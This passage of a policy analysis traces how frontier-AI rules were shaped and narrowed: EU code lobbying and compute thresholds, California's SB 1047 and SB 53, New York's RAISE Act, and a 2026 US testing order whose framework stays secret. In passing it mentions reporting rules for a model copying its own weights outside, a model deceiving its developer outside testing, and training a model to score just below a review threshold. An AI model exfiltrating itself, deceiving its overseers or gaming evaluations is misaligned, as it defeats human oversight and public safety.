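Critics of the process complained mainly about these meetings. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that a joint investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl named Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the firms with privileged access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government's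 mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. Nemitz and Oueslati said in June that the Commission had again given a few leading American companies special access near the end of the drafting.

The case for separate meetings is that the code would be useless if no developer signed it, and that only developers could explain how they test their models. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that parts of civil society applauded the drafting process for its inclusiveness, but found its pace and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. The complaint about technical knowledge fits Wagner's account of information capture.

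The need for technical advice doesn't explain why the meetings had to exclude everyone else. The experts could have published summaries, as ACUS recommends for private contacts in American rulemaking. The two campaign groups also alleged conflicts of interest in the making of the code. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that they took their complaint to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, saying the Commission had failed to respond.

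Industry saw the same process very differently. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and the second draft as overly prescriptive. Each side believed the drafters were listening to the other, as one would expect from Yackee's work on complaints of capture.

#### What moved, and when

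The clearest cut removed large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every company with a systemic-risk model must assess. The first two drafts included it, and the third made it optional. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must still look for other risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to conclude that discrimination isn't one of them.

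IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* notes that when the experts finished the code, the Commission had not yet published its guidance on who counts as a provider of a general-purpose model. The guidelines followed later in July. In its April consultation version, the Commission had suggested that a model was general-purpose if its training used more than 10²² operations and it could generate text or images. The final guidelines raised the figure to 10²³, so a model trained with 5 × 10²² operations was no longer in scope.

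The most important threshold, 10²⁵ for systemic risk, did not change, as predicted. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had described attempts to raise it. The Commission didn't add a revenue condition either. It also told developers to count the computation they spend on generating synthetic training data. Models therefore reach the threshold sooner, so its coverage grew slightly instead of shrinking. Coverage under the lower threshold shrank because the number changed.

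The prediction about modified models did better. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵. A company that spends 10²⁴ operations teaching the model to find software flaws uses less than 3% of the original amount and takes on no provider's duties, however dangerous the new skill. The rule is practical because a company can check it before starting work, and it spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes. But it measures only computation, and a small amount can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

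The rules on reporting incidents partly contradict the prediction. The AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has happened, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. But the code also requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and it counts the theft of a model's weights, or a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, as such a breach. A company may therefore have to report copies that its engineers deleted before anyone was hurt.

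The prediction about timing was the least accurate. The AI Act's preamble lists discrimination among the risks of general-purpose models, and the first draft of the code included it too. The drafters cut it after companies had seen two drafts and objected to them. The change from 10²² to 10²³ also followed a public consultation. Comments, private meetings or pressure from Washington could have led to both changes, but both came after the public had a text to read. This may be partly because the EU published drafts unusually early, while the experts were still deciding what to include. An American agency usually has a nearly finished rule by the time it asks for comments.

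When the code came out, the Commission refused industry's largest request, a delay in enforcing the act. Meta then declined to sign the code, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. It is therefore hard to say that the companies got the text they wanted, though a company can succeed in weakening a text and still refuse to sign it.

### State laws

California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it after many technology companies opposed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a replacement by the same senator. Neither is an agency rule, so we can't use them to test predictions about a rulemaking docket, but comparing them shows which parts of the scope were narrowed or dropped.

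| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Operators of computing clusters | Must check who their customers are | No duty |
| Internal use | Safety duties apply before the developer uses the model | Large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks |
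| A model's weights leak but nobody is hurt | Reportable if the leak raises the risk of critical harm | Usually not reportable |
| Who can change the threshold | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature |

The law kept the 10²⁶ threshold and added a revenue condition, as predicted. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $100 million a year must still publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but it does not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Dropping the cost condition slightly widened the law's scope, because there are now fewer grounds for exempting a model above 10²⁶.

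SB 53 also no longer covers cluster operators. Its definition of an incident is mostly limited to actual harm, where the earlier definition included possible harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. The exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it outside a test in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if no harm results.

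Modified models are harder to classify. The law counts the operations used in the original training run together with those used in a developer's later changes. Under a literal reading, a second company that uses 10²⁴ operations to modify a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ might be a frontier developer. But a court could decide that a company that only adjusted someone else's model has not "trained" one.

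Company pressure and the veto are both possible explanations for these differences. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security. The revenue condition in SB 53 does not address that objection, since it concentrates the main duties on even fewer companies, but it does address the complaint that SB 1047 would burden start-ups. The experts Newsom convened after the veto favoured transparency over liability, which probably explains the new law's general approach more than its particular definitions.

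SB 53 gives no agency the power to change the threshold. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology is to recommend changes to the definitions, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. So there may never be a rulemaking docket on the threshold. Companies will have to make their case to legislators, who don't have to answer comments in writing. If legislators do nothing, the threshold will stay at 10²⁶ while training methods improve.

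Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law, with a revenue test instead of one based on training costs. The act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. New York is more likely than California to provide a test of the predictions, because if that office issues a rule, anyone could compare it with the statute, the draft and the comments. Rules under Illinois's law would allow the same comparison.

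Congress could intervene first. In June 2026, a bipartisan discussion draft proposed a federal framework that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If such a law passed, companies would not need to argue over the definitions in the state laws it overrode.

### The testing framework without a docket

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It asks developers of "covered frontier models" to voluntarily let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before the developers share it with outside partners. The order expressly gives the government no power to require a licence.

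Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. This account comes from a lobbying firm's briefing, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The earlier version allowed 90 days for review, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a comparison with the leaked draft that found no other major difference and called the result a significant loss for Sacks's side. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded instead that opponents of regulation still dominated the administration.

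The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30, before any official text appeared, fits the prediction that narrowing happens early. But the length of a review is part of a duty, not the order's scope, which depends on what counts as a "covered frontier model". The government determines that through a classified benchmark. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen called the definition the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out.

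The administration did not hold a notice-and-comment rulemaking, and a framework that is truly voluntary does not need one. An article on Just Security, a legal analysis site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a binding permit system without a statute to support it, and the order invokes none.

#### Whether "voluntary" is accurate

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to. The government cleared a broad release on July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that these steps together amount to licensing.

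The Center often criticizes Trump, but OpenAI's own statement supports the Center's account of the GPT-5.6 release. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose access to its customers, so it had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. Other developers might not face the same treatment, since the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the export-control letter "standardless" and pointed to contested technical facts and personality conflicts behind it.

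The predictions were based on the assumption that an administration hostile to regulation would drop discretionary rules, and in 2025 the Trump administration did. None of them anticipated that in 2026 it would intervene in the release of particular models more forcefully than Biden's order had proposed. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required companies to report, but would not have stopped them from releasing anything.

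Some companies now seem to want clearer rules, whereas the predictions assumed that companies mostly want narrower ones. The industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, but by late June some companies were "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A published definition limits officials as well as companies. A developer that knows the threshold can plan around it, and can go to court if officials apply the rules to a model below it.

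#### What the government has withheld

HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted that the framework's procedures, standards and definitions were still unpublished in July. An official then said the administration had finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration still had not released the text as of September 10.

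Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first produced 132 pages, which revealed very little. Marcus (2026) published the first of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30, the government withheld the key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

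Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government's index of withheld records lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. Two of them would allow a real test of the predictions. One is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. The other is a draft of an order on AI security dated May 24, three days after Trump declined to sign the first version and nine days before he signed the last. Together with the leaked draft and the signed order, the May 24 draft would help show what changed during those twelve days, though not necessarily who asked for the changes.

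For the framework itself, the government cited exemptions for classified information, material that another statute protects, and internal deliberations. The exemption for deliberations is the hardest to justify if the framework is finished, because it mainly protects advice that officials give before a decision. The exemption for classified information may be enough by itself, since details of how the government tests a model's hacking skills could help an attacker, or help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold.

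That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret but a weaker one for hiding what triggers a review. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes publishing an operational threshold and keeping the tests classified, much as export controls on chips use public measures of processor speed. Without a published trigger, outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers. Conner (2026) raises this question in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, and also asks who has access to the framework. If the largest developers have read it and smaller ones have not, the larger firms have an advantage that a public comment period would not have given them.

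The framework therefore cannot be used to test the predictions about the threshold, the definition of a developer, internal use, modifications and incidents. The secrecy doesn't show whether companies shaped it.

The administration also circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that company representatives and the heads of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals on December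 3. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by December 31, and control standards and board reviews have January deadlines, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The accord applies to the companies that signed it, so it needs no compute threshold to determine who has made these commitments. Microsoft has not signed it, although the Center for American Progress counts it among the American companies developing frontier models.
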